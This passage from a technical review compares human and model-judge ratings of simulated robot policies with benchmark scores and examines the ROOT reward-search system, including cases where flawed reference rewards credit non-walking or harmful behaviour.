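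| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.78 means that people order about 79% of pairs the same way as the benchmark. Correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 correspond to 62% and 59%. These conversions are rough because the raters used a five-point scale and the correlations mix clips from different tasks, while a search compares policies on the same task.

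The two people's completion ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips they both rated, so they mostly saw the same thing, even where their ratings didn't match the benchmark.

On Assistax, human raters were too generous. The robot arm reached the person and held a plausible position, but from the camera's distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. They also couldn't see the contact force, and the benchmark score counts only steps where the tool is in place and that force meets a set condition. The estimate of 0.36 is also imprecise (95% interval 0.00 to 0.76) because the clips covered only five tasks.

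On MuJoCo, the raters had similar trouble judging speed.

### When the reference reward is wrong

On HumanoidBench, the raters' assessments were harsher than the benchmark scores, largely because the scoring was flawed. The score used for this comparison was the environment's own reward, which for walking combines terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to take normal steps.

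Of the 67 learned policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. To show that this was not only a result of the training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward.

The correlation of 0.26 is weak evidence that people can't judge walking from video, because it compares their ratings with a score that a policy can earn without walking. Most clips were also rated at the bottom of the scale, with an average of only 0.10, and a correlation is hard to detect when ratings vary so little. On HumanoidBench people noticed something the reward didn't measure, whereas on Assistax they lacked information that was available in the simulator. The environment's reward in Yu's lunar-lander experiment had a fault similar to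 HumanoidBench's.

Assistax's reference reward can also miss harmful behaviour. One itch-scratching policy scored well on it while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents human preferences, but a search that selected by the reference reward alone could have kept it.

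The raters also scored naturalness, meaning how closely the behaviour matched the way they expected the task to be done. Of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings. A judge asked only about completion would have no basis for rejecting those 11. However, the two raters agreed less on naturalness (correlation 0.54) than on completion (0.83), although nearly all the HumanoidBench clips received the lowest possible rating.

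### Where the model judge falls behind

BIRD's model judge receives 20 frames, spaced evenly over the run, so it gets less information than a person who watches the video. In a 1,000-step episode, that is about one frame every 50 steps, so a blow lasting ten steps has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame.

The model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the important part of the task. The researchers discovered this when they inspected the clips themselves, and they rendered them again. They also found errors in some task descriptions. A judge that must always give a score can't indicate that the outcome isn't visible, whereas CoRe's judge could decline to choose.

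The researchers then compared Claude Opus 5's ratings with the benchmark scores. People's ratings were off by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The model did as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on medium ones, but its average error on high-scoring policies was about 0.42. The faulty HumanoidBench reward is unlikely to explain the gap, because people's ratings were measured against the same scores.

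The researchers conclude that the ranking signal weakens as policies improve, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the average error alone. Suppose three policies have benchmark scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. A judge that rates them 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56 is off by 0.42 each time and still picks the right winner. A judge that rates all three 0.52 is also off by 0.42 on average, but it can't choose between them. Direct comparison would be worth trying with the second judge if the difference between the policies is visible.

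Where it isn't visible, the judge needs measurements, such as the simulator data that ERA-U provides. Asking the judge to rate its confidence may be less useful. Human ratings given with high confidence were the most accurate, with an average error of 0.19, but low-confidence ratings (0.27) were no worse than medium-confidence ones (0.32). With so few clips, all these differences could be due to chance.

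### ROOT: video descriptions guide the search

Sadikoglu and colleagues worked on requests about how a robot should move, such as making a four-legged robot trot. Their system, ROOT, keeps a record of every reward it tries. Each record contains the reward code, the trained policy, the intended change, measurements of the behaviour, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's description of the policy's videos. The records form a tree in which each reward branches from the one it revised.

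Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads these records in three roles. A proposer suggests which earlier reward to revise and how, a critic looks for flaws in the suggestion, and a strategist makes the decision. Since the video model may make errors, the proposer is instructed to trust the robot's measured movement and survival over any description that conflicts with them.

At the end, ROOT compares the written descriptions of all the policies and returns the policy whose description seems to match the request best. These descriptions come from separate viewings, unlike the paired descriptions in Gran Turismo, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

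Average accuracy, calculated from the simulator's data, fell from 51% to 11% on three tasks when the earlier records were removed from the full system. Removing the video descriptions as well reduced it to 2%. No version removed only the video descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the video model adds to the full system. The reported uncertainties cover only repeated runs of the selected policies, not repeated searches.

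### Why a failed trot can look right

Sadikoglu and colleagues used ROOT and five earlier methods to train a simulated Unitree Go2, a robot about the size of a dog, to trot and to pace. Diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot, while legs on the same side move together in a pace. The earlier methods were Eureka; CARD; Text2Reward, which writes reward code from an instruction; Language to Rewards, which sets the weights of ready-made reward terms; and LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between trajectories.

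Three vision-language models that were not used in the search then rated each policy's posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5. Their input was views of the robot from three sides and simulator data on whether it had fallen.

| Method | Trot: rating | Trot: accuracy | Pace: rating | Pace: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 4.56 | 74.9% |
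| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.50 | 76.1% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 4.39 | 77.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 4.17 | 7.5% |

For the trot, the judges gave an average rating of 4.61 to a policy with 9.8% accuracy and 4.67 to one with 86.8%. All the average ratings in the table are multiples of 1/18, as they would be if each covered three judges, two qualities and three runs. In that case, the two policies' 18 individual ratings differ by only one point in total.

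The accuracy is a product of four numbers between 0 and 1, expressed as a percentage:

$$A = 100 \cdot S \cdot V \cdot C \cdot M$$

Here $S$ measures survival, $V$ how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, $C$ how well its foot contacts match the gait, and $M$ smoothness. Because the four terms are multiplied, a very low score on any one of them makes the accuracy low. A policy that scores 1 on three terms and 0.098 on the fourth has an accuracy of 9.8%, the same as a policy that scores about 0.56 on all four.

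We can't tell from the total what went wrong with this policy. A fall is unlikely, because the judges knew about falls and would probably have given a lower rating. The speed may have been wrong. The task description specifies only a "steady forward velocity", not 0.5 metres per second. The camera also follows the robot, so the judges had to infer its speed from the floor. A robot that trotted neatly at the wrong speed would deserve a high rating for posture and coordination but still have low accuracy.

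The contacts may also have been wrong. A foot that skims the ground, or lands slightly too late, can look much like one that lands correctly. LAPP's policies also had low accuracy and fairly high ratings, and Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude from this that such ratings can't show that coordination is correct. When they later ran ROOT's trot on a real Go2, they checked it with force readings from the feet, which showed the diagonal pairs landing together.

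Comparing two clips side by side might have exposed a difference in speed, because the judge could have compared each clip with the other. It would have helped less with contacts that neither video shows clearly. In the experiment, neither models nor people made pairwise comparisons of the trot.

The trot result is also worse than usual. Sadikoglu and colleagues report ratings and accuracies for five unusual gaits, which gives 75 pairs of policies that attempted the same gait. The ratings put 53 pairs in the same order as the accuracy and 14 in the opposite order, and tied the other eight. If a tie counts as half right, the ratings were right 76% of the time. The racing judge's figure was similar, at 74%, but it measured agreement with people rather than with accuracy.

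Many of those 75 pairs were easy because one policy nearly succeeded and the other failed. On the pace, four methods had accuracies between 75% and 78%, and the ratings put only one of their six pairs in the right order, with four reversed and one tied. Such small differences may not matter much in practice. A more serious problem is that Language to Rewards had the highest average rating of the five earlier methods across the study's seven tasks, even though its trot and pace were only 9.8% and 13.7% accurate.

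### People's preferences for ROOT

People did compare videos in pairs for three other gaits: a canter by the Go2, and a sideways crawl and a spider-like creep by a simulated four-legged "ant". Each pair showed one policy from ROOT and one from an earlier method, in random order and without labels. Raters chose the video that better matched the request or said that neither clearly did. They preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons where they chose a video, depending on the gait.

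A rate of 51% is practically an even split. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so 63% would be distinguishable from an even split. Leaving out ties also makes a preference look stronger than it is. If people saw no clear difference in 40 of 100 pairs and chose ROOT in 35 of the remaining 60, ROOT's preference rate would be 58%, although they preferred it in only 35% of all pairs.

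The preference rates pool all five earlier methods, which differed widely in quality. On the sideways crawl, Eureka and CARD had accuracies below 2%, ROOT had 48% and Text2Reward had 65%. Sadikoglu and colleagues suggest that people preferred ROOT's crawl despite its lower accuracy because foot contacts don't capture everything people notice. This is plausible, since the request also asked the ant to keep its body low, while the accuracy measure mainly covers which legs move together. But ROOT could also have got its preference rate by beating the weak methods and losing to Text2Reward. Separate preference rates for each method would show which explanation is right.
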